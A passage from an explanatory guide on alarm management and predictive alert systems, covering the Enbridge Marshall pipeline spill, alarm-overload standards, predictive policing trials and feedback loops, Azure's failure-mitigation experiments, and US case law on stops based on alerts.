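The next morning, staff restarted the line twice and pumped for about an hour and a half in total. More leak alarms went off, and staff noticed that much more oil was going in than coming out, but they still blamed column separation. They pumped about 683,000 gallons into the broken pipe, 81% of the spill. A supervisor had already approved a third start when a gas company worker phoned at 11:17 a.m. to report oil on the ground. Staff began closing valves within five minutes.

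Column separation, in which a bubble forms in the pipe, was a natural first guess. InsideClimate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports that it had happened three times on the same line in the previous 12 months. But column separation usually occurs where the pipe changes height, and the area around Marshall was fairly flat. Pumping should also have filled the bubble and raised the pressure, but it didn't rise. Based on the pipe's dimensions, 683,000 gallons would fill about 3.6 miles of completely empty pipe.

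Enbridge already had a rule that should have limited the damage. The Tyee's *Enbridge Oil Spill* (2012) reports that operators who found abnormal pressure or flow had to shut the line down within ten minutes. The company had introduced the rule after staff took hours to detect a rupture in Minnesota in 1991. Canada's National Energy Board found that Enbridge didn't follow approved procedures at Marshall.

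A harmless explanation needs its own limit. A rule could, for example, have let staff blame column separation only until they had pumped in enough oil to fill half a mile of empty pipe. At that morning's average rate, they would have reached the limit in about 12 minutes, and the spill would have been about 70% smaller. As with the 50°F rule for wheel bearings, the company would need to set the real limit from past records, in this case of column separations.

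### What alarm-management standards require

The main guides to preventing alarm overload are ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, guidance from an association of industrial companies that use engineering equipment. Both treat an alarm as a request for action, so a message that needs no response belongs in a log or on a status screen. Their procedure amounts to these steps:

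1. Write down what counts as an alarm, how to set priorities, and who may change them.
2. For each proposed alarm, record the likely cause, what will happen if nobody acts, the operator's response and the time available. Remove the alarm if there is no useful response or not enough time for one.
3. Set its priority by how serious the consequences are and how quickly the operator must act. A common target is about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high priority.
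4. Choose thresholds and short delays that stop an alarm from switching on and off repeatedly when a reading hovers near its limit.
5. Train operators, test the alarms, and review any change before making it.
6. Count the alarms each operator receives, fix the worst sources, and audit the whole system regularly.

IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, says one lesson of Milford Haven is that operators should have no more alarms than they can effectively monitor.

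The workload limits apply to each operator:

| Situation | Alarm rate | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Up to about one every 10 minutes (roughly 150 a day) | Likely to be acceptable |
| Normal operation | About one every 5 minutes (roughly 300 a day) | About the most an operator can manage |
| Normal operation | More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Under 10 | Should be manageable |
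| First 10 minutes after a major upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Over 100 | Definitely excessive |

Split evenly between two operators, the rate in the last minutes at Milford Haven was about 125 alarms each per ten minutes.

These limits are rules of thumb for process plants, and a dispatcher who has to phone someone about every alert may be able to handle far fewer. The count should include alerts from every system the person watches, because systems from three vendors could each stay within the limit and together overwhelm the operator.

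### Ranking public-health alerts

Some organisations have too much data for anyone to review each possible alarm in advance. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University checks up to five million public-health data points a day for outbreaks and reporting errors. The statistical thresholds it tried produced tens of thousands of alerts a day, according to the group's paper, *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025).

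Reviewers stopped using the alerts and went back to browsing the data by hand, guided partly by the news. They missed important events, especially in smaller regions. When the alerts had shown little of interest, reviewers also could not tell whether the day was calm or the threshold was badly chosen.

The group replaced the thresholds with a ranking. Software now scores each data point by how far it departs from what reviewers would expect and lists the largest departures first. A reviewer works down the list until the remaining items no longer seem worth the time. Maps and filters help reviewers set aside unimportant data, such as measures that a provider no longer updates.

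Over three months, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as when browsing by hand, and recorded up to 49 in a session instead of one or two. They were five or six times as fast as with an earlier, plain ranked list, so the ranking may account for roughly a tenfold gain and the better screens for the rest.

Joshi and colleagues compared their system with manual browsing because reviewers had already given up on the alerts. They had designed the system themselves, and the group had only three reviewers. Recording more events doesn't show how many important ones were further down the list, so somebody should regularly check a random sample of low-ranked items. Ranking suits a daily review better than an emergency such as a burst pipe or a crash, where an alert can't wait for someone to reach it on the list.

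### Predicting an operator's mistakes

If overload makes mistakes more likely, a control room might be able to detect the overload early enough to send help. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether records a plant already keeps could predict a wrong response. The analysis covered 87 people, mostly chemical engineering students, who dealt with three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The hardest fault set off a flood of alarms as a reactor was at risk of overheating.

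Their best model classified 89.5% of the outcomes correctly, compared with about 72% for always predicting success (calculated from their published results). The model identified 78% of the failures, and 84% of the failures it predicted were real. The number of alarms was the strongest predictor, followed by which fault the person faced. How quickly people first reacted didn't help predict the outcome.

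A supervisor couldn't yet use this as a forecast. The researchers counted alarms over the whole exercise, and an operator's mistakes can set off more alarms, so a high count may partly result from failure. A fairer test would use only the first few minutes of data to predict what happens next, preferably with experienced operators in a real control room.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Removing alarms that need no response is the safest place to start, because it doesn't reduce detection of anything an operator could act on. Prioritising alarms probably helps too, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. In the alarm flood studied by Amazu and colleagues, the estimated chance of success was 22% without prioritised alarms and 52% with them in the main model, but 31% and 38% in a second model of the same data. The two groups received similar numbers of alarms, so the improvement probably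 came from knowing which ones mattered. Two other groups had both prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, one of them with AI advice too, and did worse than the 52% group in the main model.

Agencies can reduce false alarms for the public by warning a smaller area. Melvin and Nguyen (2025), in *AWARE*, note that American rules allow emergency phone alerts to reach only about a tenth of a mile beyond the target area. They also propose suppressing repeated notices about the same hazard. Doing so should reduce annoyance, but their simulation didn't test whether people would respond better.

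LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment directly supports stating a calibrated probability. Doing so also changes what people expect. If a forecast gives a 30% chance of ice and none forms, the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, whereas a plain "ice warning" would look mistaken. An organisation should still test the wording on its own staff, since displays of confidence made no significant difference in the wider research on people working with AI.

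Operators also need to learn what each alert turned out to be. Otherwise, they may take an alarm that stops as confirmation that nothing was wrong, as may have happened at Marshall. The person who handled the alert should receive the result, including any cause that a crew finds days later. There is less evidence on feedback alone than on feedback combined with planted test cases.

People get worse at finding things they rarely see, and planted cases address this problem. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in images that resembled baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues reduced such misses by adding short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people got feedback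 on their answers. Airport screening systems similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images.

Frequent planted cases can also make people report more things that aren't there. A planted gun alert must never reach armed officers, and the operator should learn immediately after responding that it was a test.

Some research on long, uneventful watches supports rotation. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watching a clock-like display for rare jumps of its pointer began missing more of them within the first half hour. Changing tasks before attention drops is therefore sensible, but it doesn't guarantee a fresh judgment. At Marshall, more than one shift accepted column separation as the cause. The incoming operator should look at the readings before hearing the outgoing operator's explanation, and the handover note should separate what staff have confirmed from what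 they have assumed.

### Signs that people are responding less

A fall in compliance leaves traces in the alarm log. Over-reliance is harder to detect because the log may be empty for periods when the system was silent and nobody was watching. The last two measures below help detect it.

| Measure | Sign of decline | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledge | It lengthens, or drops to a second or two | Operators may acknowledge alarms in bulk just to stop the noise |
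| Share dismissed unread | It rises, especially for one type of alert | The title may be enough to recognise a duplicate |
| Share followed by the defined response | It falls | Staff may tick the box without doing the work |
| Alarms silenced or switched off | The number rises | Maintenance can be a valid reason |
| Checks of the readings while the system is silent | They become rarer | Opening a screen doesn't mean reading it |
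| Planted faults that staff find without an alert | The share falls | Staff may learn to recognise the tests |

Supervisors should break these figures down by type of alert and compare them with the same shift's earlier record. One night's figures are imprecise. If an operator catches 18 of 20 planted cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 68% to 99%, so it may take several months of tests to detect a modest decline.

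Measures of response speed can also look good during a disaster. At Marshall, at least four people knew about the first leak alarm within minutes, and the analyst had an explanation for it seven minutes after the pipe burst. A monthly review should therefore include a sample of alerts that staff closed as harmless. Somebody who didn't handle those alerts should check what evidence supported each explanation and whether anyone looked for evidence against it.

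## Judging the system once people act on its alerts

The measures used so far work best when nobody responds to the alerts, because a successful response prevents the event that would have confirmed the alert. If a crew answers an alert by replacing a worn part and the pump keeps running, the log shows an alert with no failure after it, just as it would for a false alarm. The same happens when a patrol car waits in an area where a break-in was forecast and none occurs.

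### How prevention hides a good forecast

In an invented example, software covers 10,000 pump-weeks a year, and 100 pumps would fail if nobody intervened. The software gives 200 alerts, 80 of them for pumps that are about to fail. The record of pump failures then depends on how good the repair crews are.

| | Nobody acts | Crews prevent 20% of the failures they are warned about | Crews prevent 90% |
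|---|---|---|---|
| Failures after an alert | 80 | 64 | 8 |
| Failures without an alert | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All failures | 100 | 84 | 28 |
| Apparent precision | 40% | 32% | 4% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 76% | 29% |

The software is identical in all three columns. With the best crews, failures fall by 72%, yet the software looks worst. A manager who saw only the 4% figure might cancel the contract, and failures would go back up. A Brier score calculated from the same record would mislead in the same way.

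If e is the share of impending failures that the response prevents:

apparent precision = true precision × (1 − e)

The log shows only the apparent precision, which is the share of alerts followed by a failure. An apparent precision of 4% could come from a system that is right 40% of the time with crews who prevent 90% of failures, or from one that is right 5% of the time with crews who prevent 20%. More data of the same kind won't show which is true.

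### Four ways to separate the forecast from the response

The most direct remedy is *randomised response*, in which a random draw decides which alerts people act on. If the water company held back its crews on one alert in ten, about 8 of those 20 pumps would fail, which gives the true precision of 40%. About 7 of the other 180 (4%) would fail, so the response prevents about 90% of failures. The estimate is rough, since 8 out of 20 is consistent with a precision anywhere from 19% to 64%, and the company would have about seven failures that crews would have prevented. If staff overrule the draw when an alert looks serious, the held-back group will contain only the mild cases.

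Evaluators can also use a random draw to choose between two responses. In Los Angeles, the draw determined whether police patrolled the boxes chosen by the model or those chosen by analysts, so no division went without patrols.

*Staggered introduction* suits a system that every site will eventually get. A company that can equip three pumping stations a quarter can choose the order at random, then compare stations that have the system with those still waiting over the same months. A mild winter would affect both groups, so it wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the system. Staggering the start across neighbourhoods would have helped in Sarasota, where crime was already falling.

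*Unshown forecasts* go into a log that nobody on duty can see. Plainfield came close to this by accident, because its officers rarely visited the predicted places. The method measures accuracy but not whether a response works, and ordinary patrols may still prevent some of the predicted crimes.

The last method compares cases *just above and just below the threshold*. Under the pump table, a pump with a 12.6% chance of failure gets an immediate inspection, while a pump at 12.4% gets only a remote check first. The two pumps are almost equally likely to fail, so if failure rates differ across many such pairs, the immediate inspection is probably the cause. The result applies only to pumps near 12.5%. The method also fails if operators raise scores above the threshold for pumps they're worried about.

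### When holding back a response is wrong

Withholding a response at random as a test is unethical if there is good reason to think the response works, the harm would be serious or irreversible, and the people at risk haven't agreed to the test. For example, nobody should decide at random whether to evacuate the valley below a failing dam.

There are several substitutes:

- Randomise between two responses that experts consider equally good, such as sending an engineer tonight or lowering the water level tonight.
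- Where crews can't reach every alert, draw lots among alerts of equal priority. Somebody would have had to wait anyway.
- Use the threshold comparison, which changes nothing about who gets help.
- Record the condition of whatever the crew repairs. If a mechanic finds a cracked bearing, the alert was right even though the pump never failed. A second mechanic who doesn't know which pumps had alerts should judge the parts, along with some from pumps that had none, because people tend to find the damage they expect.

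Roadside searches need almost none of this, because the search itself shows whether the tip was right. An agency can measure the precision of its tips just by recording the result of every search, including those that find nothing.

### Shreveport: forecasts against hot-spot maps

In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested whether forecasts reduced property crime more than the maps of recent crimes they already used. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), by Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood of RAND, an American research institute, describes a seven-month trial in six districts. A random draw within groups of similar districts assigned three to forecasts and three to the usual maps. All six districts had overtime money for special operations. The forecast maps marked a block in orange if its chance of a property crime in the next month was 40% to 60%, and in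 red if the chance was higher.

Crime fell by about 40 offences per district in the forecast group and 24 in the other group, compared with the same months of 2011. The difference of 16 has a standard error of about 54, so it is not statistically significant, and the results are consistent with either a large benefit or a large harm.

Two of the three forecast districts had a 35% drop relative to their comparison districts in the first four months. Overtime in the forecast group then fell from about 1,200 hours a month to just over 400, and the advantage disappeared. RAND warns that the two groups had diverged by as much in earlier years without any trial, so the early drop may not mean that the forecasts worked while officers had time to use them.

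The forecasts may also have added little. The marked blocks hardly changed from month to month, and officers looking at a new map said they already knew where the hot spots were. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the trial, suggests that future research measure how far the two kinds of map send officers to different places. A department could check this cheaply before paying for a trial, which will find no difference if the maps mostly match.

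### Philadelphia: what to do with a forecast

Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, studied what police should do once they have a forecast. They randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. In the first group, officers heard about the forecast areas at roll-call. In the second, a marked car also patrolled those areas and did little else, and in the third an unmarked car did so. The fourth group had no access to the forecasting software.

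Each day, the software chose three 500-by-500-foot squares in each district for an eight-hour shift. The researchers counted crimes in those squares and in adjacent ones, because officers had to drive through the surrounding streets. They tested property crime for three months in 2015, then drew the groups again and tested violent crime for another three months.

| Response | Property crime compared with control districts | Violent crime compared with control districts |
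|---|---|---|
| Officers told at roll-call | 11% higher | 56% higher |
| Marked car | 31% lower | 24% higher |
| Unmarked car | 13% higher | 4% higher |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the marked cars' effect on property crime runs from a 73% reduction to a 78% increase. Crediting the marked cars with the 31% drop in property crime would also mean blaming the 56% rise in violent crime on telling officers about a forecast. Chance is the likelier explanation for the rise, and it could account for the drop as well. Some outside evidence does support the marked cars, though. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite interviews in which more than 130 offenders imagined two police cars passing in a short time. Of these, 63% said they would move to another time or place and 23% said they would give up for the day.

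Even if the 31% reduction is real, it amounts to only three crimes over three months in three patrolled squares, according to Ratcliffe at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). A car on duty eight hours a day for three months works about 720 hours, or 240 hours for each crime prevented. The trial also doesn't show that the forecasts mattered, because no group sent a marked car to ordinary hot spots.

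The researchers tested the software's accuracy in the control districts, where officers weren't shown its forecasts. They deliberately didn't measure accuracy where officers had acted on the forecasts. In the control districts, the squares the software chose and their neighbours covered about 7% of the land and had 14% of the property crime. The researchers had put the software at a disadvantage by making it choose three squares in every district, however quiet.

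### Why small areas make weak trials

A trial's *power* is the chance that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. The Shreveport trial's power was between 10% and 30%, and crime would have had to fall by about 30% for the trial to detect the drop reliably.

Philadelphia had more districts but very little crime in the areas it studied. The five control districts recorded 68 property crimes there in three months. If marked cars truly prevented 31%, the other five would expect about 47. Treating crimes as independent and the districts as identical:

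difference ÷ standard error = (68 − 47) ÷ √(68 + 47) ≈ 2.0

A result has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, so even in these ideal conditions the trial would have missed a true 31% reduction about half the time. It would have needed roughly twice as many crimes to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction, and more than 20 times as many to have the same chance of detecting a 10% reduction. Differences between real districts make a reduction even harder to detect.

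Low power also distorts the results that reach statistical significance. If only a measured drop of 30% or more can be significant, every significant drop will be at least that large, however small the true effect is.

Waiting longer is one solution, but a department may change its software, commanders or tactics in the meantime. In *Was the pope to blame?*, Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020) simulated four other designs for the Philadelphia trial and found that only one, with larger patrol areas, had acceptable statistical power. Larger areas contain more crime to count, but they also expose more residents to the patrol and spread it more thinly, so the trial may be testing a weaker response.

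### Six field studies out of 161

*The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (Lee et al., 2024) sorts 161 studies of place-based forecasting into four classes by strength of evidence. Only six were in the two strongest classes, which required use in the field. The other 155 used past data, and no officer acted on the results.

Of 134 retrospective studies that tested a forecasting method, 130 reported favourable results. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to publication bias, since researchers are more likely to submit a study when the method works. In any case, these studies can't show whether acting on a forecast prevents crime.

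The six field studies are also weaker than the R Street Institute's description suggests. It describes all six as randomised and as accounting for crime moving elsewhere, but only three tested whether crime had moved, and one, on traffic enforcement in Nashville, gave no information about a control group. The strongest result was a fall of about 20% in calls to police in Lowell, Massachusetts. Researchers had picked the hot spots there using emergency calls and officers' knowledge, and responses were tailored to each place, so few people would credit the result to an algorithm.

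The review counts five of the six as showing some effect. One is Philadelphia, where the review describes the 31% result as significant, although the trial's own report does not. The review also left out systems that use only police crime data, which excludes the Los Angeles trial. The evidence that acting on crime forecasts works therefore comes from a handful of trials that tested different things.

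### Chicago's list of people at risk

In 2013, Chicago police tried to forecast which people, rather than which places, would be involved in gun violence. Their Strategic Subjects List named the 426 people with the highest estimated risk, and local commanders were supposed to arrange preventive help or warnings. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with similar people who weren't, and looked at the city's homicide trend. People on the list were neither more nor less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Individuals* page rates the study as rigorous and its result as "no evidence of effect".

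The list seems to have changed who got arrested. People on it were more likely than the matched comparison group to be arrested for a shooting, and Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used it as a source of leads, although matching can't rule out hidden differences between the two groups. If officers did use the list that way, counting arrests would have made it look more accurate than it was. This is the opposite of the problem with the pumps, where acting on the alerts hid correct forecasts. Victimisation is the better outcome to score, because officers with the list have much less influence over who is recorded as having been shot.

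### How patrols change the data

Police record more offences in the places they patrol. If those records go back into the model, it may send more patrols to the same places, whether or not more crime happens there.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, tested this with drug offences in Oakland, California. They used a national health survey and the city's demographics to estimate where drug use took place. Estimated use was spread across most of Oakland, but police records were concentrated in a few largely poor, non-white neighbourhoods. When they ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records, it would have sent officers back to those neighbourhoods. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. When they then assumed that patrols would raise recorded offences by 20% wherever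 the algorithm sent them, the predicted risk rose steadily in the places it had already targeted.

The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what could happen rather than what did. Drug offences are also close to the worst case, because they usually have no victim to report them.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) explains the mechanism with an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded offence in district A and each black ball for one in district B. Every morning, the police department draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends its only patrol to the matching district. If the patrol finds an offence, the department adds another ball of that colour.

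Suppose both districts have the same amount of crime, but the urn starts with six red balls and four black. On average, A will keep getting 60% of the patrols, though any single run can settle at almost any split. The split has no tendency to return to 50%, because the department never learns about offences in the district it didn't visit.

A real difference between the districts grows out of proportion. If p is the share of red balls, n the number of balls, and a and b the chances that a patrol finds an offence in A and in B:

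average daily change in p ≈ p(1 − p)(a − b) ÷ n

If a is 20% and b is 15%, this is always positive, so A's share climbs towards 100%. A split proportional to the offences would be 57% to 43%. The share climbs slowly because n keeps growing. Starting from ten balls of each colour, B would still get about 24% of patrols when A had 1,000 balls, and 9% when A had 100,000. A's share would climb faster in a model that discards old records.

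Ensign and colleagues propose giving less weight to offences found in the district that gets more patrols. When the patrol finds an offence in A, the department adds a red ball only with a probability equal to B's current share of the balls, and vice versa. This cancels the effect of the extra visits, and the urn settles at 57%. Dividing offences found by hours of patrol is a rougher way to do the same thing.

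### How far victims' reports help

Defenders of these systems reply that most of them forecast burglary and theft, which victims report whether or not a patrol is nearby. The reply has some force, and the urn can show how much. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but a patrol records one offence a day in A and only half an offence a day in B, perhaps because officers stop more people in A. Victims also report r offences a day in each district. In the long run, A's share of patrols settles where:

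p = (r + p) ÷ [2r + p + 0.5(1 − p)]

| Victims' reports per district per day | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 0.1 | 84% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 5 | 51% |

The feedback loop is therefore serious for drug offences but weak for crimes that victims nearly always report. Ensign and colleagues also found that residents' reports reduce the runaway effect without removing it. But the problem may be worse in practice than in the urn model, because the model divides patrols in proportion to the records, while software that always picks the top-ranked squares can turn a small difference into a large one.

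It also matters whether a system really uses only victims' reports. According to the National Academies, Ratcliffe said that Philadelphia's did. The Los Angeles model also used incidents that police had discovered themselves, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes.

Even a system that uses only victims' reports will favour places where people report more. That bias doesn't create a runaway feedback loop, but it never corrects itself. Patrols may also change how much people report. Officers in two of the Shreveport districts told RAND that residents became more willing to call in with tips after the operations began, and a model could count the extra tips as more crime.

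Successful patrols have the opposite effect on the data. If they deter burglars, reports fall, the model lowers its risk estimate for the area, and the patrols leave. The National Institute of Justice advises researchers to consider how offenders' responses might change a forecast's accuracy. A system can guard against both errors by sometimes sending patrols to places it didn't rank highest. Philadelphia's software did this to a small extent, although its developers added the randomness because officers in another city got bored of visiting the same squares.

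### Testing responses to failing servers

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, routinely runs controlled experiments on predicted failures. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes the system, Narya, which predicts which servers are about to fail and chooses how to respond to each. For example, Narya can move customers' virtual machines (the software computers they rent) to another server, stop new ones from starting on the failing server, or restart it.

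Engineers used to apply a fixed rule to each type of warning. Narya instead assigns flagged servers to different responses at random and counts how many interruptions customers have afterwards. Because it compares servers with the same warning, it can find the better response without knowing which servers would have failed.

An even split would keep giving many servers the worse response after it was fairly clear which response was better. Narya can therefore also use a *bandit* method, which shifts servers towards whichever response is doing best. In one common version, the software keeps a range of plausible interruption rates for each response. For each new server, it draws a random value from each range and chooses the response with the lowest value. It soon uses a poor response only rarely, but still tries it occasionally while its range overlaps with the others, so it can detect if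 a hardware change makes that response the best.

In 15 months of use, Narya reduced interruptions by an average of 26% compared with the fixed rules. Azure is well suited to random assignment because it has huge numbers of similar servers, results arrive within days, and a wrong choice usually causes an interruption rather than an injury. A water company with 40 pumps could also assign actions randomly, but it would wait years for an answer unless it pooled results with other companies.

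### A review routine

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. The police department's inspector general had found too little data to show whether it reduced crime, according to the R Street Institute. After years of use, that is mostly a failure of record-keeping. For each alert, and for a random sample of periods without one, the log should contain:

| Entry | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
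| Forecast probability and software version | To score the forecast and separate old versions from new |
| Who saw the alert, and when | To identify forecasts that nobody could have acted on |
| How staff chose the response: random draw, fixed rule or judgement | Only the first two allow a fair comparison |
| What people did, and for how long | To tell a failed response from one that never happened |
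| Outcome, and who reported it | To separate victims' reports and sensor readings from what responders found |
| Condition of any part removed | To recognise a failure that a crew prevented |

The reviewer should separately re-estimate how often the event follows an alert when nobody acts and how much of the harm the response prevents. Re-estimating after every bad week mostly measures luck, so the reviewer should wait until enough events have accumulated, perhaps 30, but still review the estimates at least once a year and after any change to the software, sensors or response. Between reviews, a monthly count is enough to spot a broken data feed.

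Whoever approves the system should write down beforehand what would suspend it. Reasonable grounds are:

- The true precision has fallen below the threshold for the cheapest worthwhile response.
- A trial with adequate power has found that the response doesn't help.
- Patrols or inspections are concentrating in one area while independent reports from there stay flat.
- The log no longer shows who acted on what.
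- Harm to bystanders, such as fruitless stops, has passed an agreed limit.

The first ground takes more evidence than people expect. For the pump that is worth inspecting when its chance of failure is above 1.7%, the true failure rate could still be about 3% after 100 alerts in a row with no response and no failure. Ruling out a rate of 1.7% takes about 175 such alerts in a row.

Purves and Jenkins (2023) go further than suspension in *A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management*, writing that it may not be ethically acceptable to adopt such systems at all if police departments and developers can't meet the framework's standards.

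When the system is suspended, staff should go back to the previous method, such as a hot-spot map or a fixed inspection schedule, while the software keeps making forecasts that they don't see. Those forecasts then provide the evidence for deciding whether to bring the system back. For a gas or pressure alarm, staff need a replacement in place before they switch anything off.

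## What the law allows on the strength of an alert

The owner of a pump can send an inspector on a 2% chance of failure, because the owner pays for any mistake. When police act on an alert, the person they stop bears much of the cost of a mistake, and a good average result isn't enough to make the stop lawful. The grounds that the law requires rise with how far an action intrudes on a particular person. In the United States, the position is roughly this:

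| Action | Grounds usually required | Is an unexplained alert enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting one's own pump or bridge | None | Yes |
| Entering someone else's building to inspect it | Consent, a warrant or an emergency | Not by itself |
| Closing a road for safety | Legal power to manage traffic and a safety reason | Often |
| Sending a patrol to a public street | None | Yes |
| Stopping one person or car | Reasonable suspicion of a crime or traffic offence | No |
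| Arresting someone or fully searching a car without consent | Probable cause | No, unless tests have shown the source to be reliable |

### Inspections, road closures and roadblocks

General facts about a building can justify an inspection without evidence of a fault there. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the US Supreme Court ruled that housing inspectors need a warrant if the occupant refuses entry, but that a judge may grant one based on the building's age or the condition of the area. A ranking of old boilers by risk might therefore help a city obtain a warrant, if the city could show how it made the ranking.

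Stopping every car to look for a criminal is different from closing a road, which affects all drivers equally and accuses nobody. Judge Diaz set out the rules for such stops in a separate opinion in *United States v. Curry* (2020), a decision by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a police stop in Virginia. Police may not set up a checkpoint just to look for crime in general. They may use a roadblock to catch a dangerous fugitive, but it must suit the emergency and follow a system that leaves officers little choice about whom to stop. In the cases Diaz reviewed, officers also had a way to recognise the suspect, such as a description or a tracking device hidden in stolen cash. A forecast that a robbery is likely tonight does not establish an emergency or give officers a way to recognise the robber.

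### Why an unexplained tip isn't enough to stop someone

To stop a person, an officer needs *reasonable suspicion*: specific facts suggesting that the person has committed or is about to commit a crime. American courts put this standard well below "more likely than not" but don't define it as a percentage. *Probable cause*, the standard for an arrest, is higher.

The leading case on unexplained tips is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida v. J.L.* (2000). An anonymous caller told police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers frisked three young men there and took a gun from the 15-year-old in the plaid shirt. The Court unanimously ruled the search unlawful. The caller had given no basis for the claim, and the officers had confirmed only the clothing and the place. Those details helped them find the right person but didn't make the claim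 that he had a gun more credible. Finding the gun couldn't justify the search, because the Court considered only what the officers knew beforehand.

An anonymous tip can be enough to act on if it is corroborated, but in law, as in statistics, the corroboration has to support the disputed claim. The Justice Department's *Florida v. J.L.* brief describes an earlier case, *Alabama v. White*, in which a tipster's accurate prediction of a suspect's movements made the tip more credible. An officer who receives a Border Patrol tip about a truck and then sees the truck has confirmed much less, because anyone on that road could have seen it and the sighting isn't evidence of what is inside.

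An alert can sometimes justify a search even if its source can't explain it. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court accepted that a trained drug-detection dog's alert can provide probable cause to search a vehicle. The Court gave more weight to controlled tests than to the dog's record in the field, because nobody learns about the drugs a dog misses there and officers may fail to find drugs that are present. Similar tests could in principle justify similar trust in alerting software. But many software alerts concern a neighbourhood or a pattern of behaviour, while a dog's alert concerns the car in front of it.

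### Gunshot alerts in court

The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Rickmon* (2020) concerned a stop in Peoria, Illinois. At 4:40 a.m., ShotSpotter reported two gunshots on North Ellis Street, a short dead-end road, and three more soon after. On the way, the dispatcher told Officer Travis Ellefritz that callers had seen several cars leaving and a man running away. About five and a half minutes after the first alert, Ellefritz stopped the only car he saw on the street. Terrill Rickmon, a passenger, had been shot in the leg. Officers found a pistol under his seat, and he received 75 months in prison for possessing a gun as a convicted felon.

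Two of the three judges upheld the stop. They compared ShotSpotter to an anonymous tipster and doubted that a single alert could provide reasonable suspicion. Besides the alert, they relied on the emergency calls, the danger of a shooting, how soon after the gunfire and how close to it the stop took place, the empty street, and the officer's experience of gunfire in the area. They left the system's reliability for another case. Peoria's police had no record of how often ShotSpotter's alerts were wrong, but Rickmon's lawyers didn't pursue that challenge at the hearing.

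Chief Judge Wood dissented because almost nothing connected the car to the shots. Ellefritz had no description of a vehicle and admitted he would have stopped any car on the street. The gunman could have run off or gone into a house, and the driver could have been leaving for an early shift.

The calls were good corroboration that somebody had fired a gun, but weak evidence about who had. The police in Peoria therefore had little to connect the crime to a person, whereas in *J.L.* they had the right person but no good evidence of a crime. Better microphones wouldn't solve the problem in Peoria. Even if an alert is certainly correct, when the gunman is equally likely to be any of ten people nearby, each has only a 10% chance of being the gunman.

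Courts also disagree about whether a more serious crime justifies a stop on weaker evidence. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW addresses use of ShotSpotter alert in assessing reasonableness of Terry stop* (2022) describes a state supreme court decision that upheld the detention of a man named Nimmer after a gunshot alert. Three justices favoured requiring less suspicion for more serious crimes, while three others stressed that the alert received no special weight. This sliding scale resembles the cost-loss rule, but it also has to allow for the harm of a mistaken stop, which may be greatest when officers expect a gun.

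These cases are a biased sample of stops. Courts usually examine a stop because police found something and the defendant wants to exclude it. People whom police stop, search and release have no evidence to exclude, and few sue. *Bang!*, a law journal article on ShotSpotter, argues that the technology often gives courts a reason to defer to police when the stop was brief and the officer's hunch proved correct.

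### Predictive policing and the Curry opinions

Police can send a patrol to a public street without suspecting anyone, so a crime forecast is usually a lawful reason to go there. *Curry* shows that the forecast adds little to officers' legal authority once they arrive.

In September 2017, four officers were patrolling a public housing estate in Richmond, Virginia, because of six shootings and two homicides there in three months. They heard gunfire and reached the area in about 35 seconds. Five to eight men were walking calmly through or around a dark field. The officers ordered several of them, including Billy Curry, to stop, and found a revolver after a struggle.

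The government conceded that the officers had no particular reason to suspect Curry, but argued that the emergency justified stopping him anyway. The court rejected this argument by nine votes to six (*Case Brief*, 2021). The majority would allow such stops only when police have specific information about a known crime and a controlled area. They also refused to give the neighbourhood's crime record special weight, because that would weaken residents' rights based on where they live.

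The court didn't decide whether predictive policing is lawful, but its judges argued about it. Judge Wilkinson, dissenting, wrote that directing patrols to likely trouble spots gets officers to an emergency sooner, with less information about who is responsible. He argued that if officers have to wait for a description, cities lose the benefit of their early arrival. Judge Thacker replied that predictive policing is "little more than racial profiling writ large", because police relying on biased records return to the same communities.

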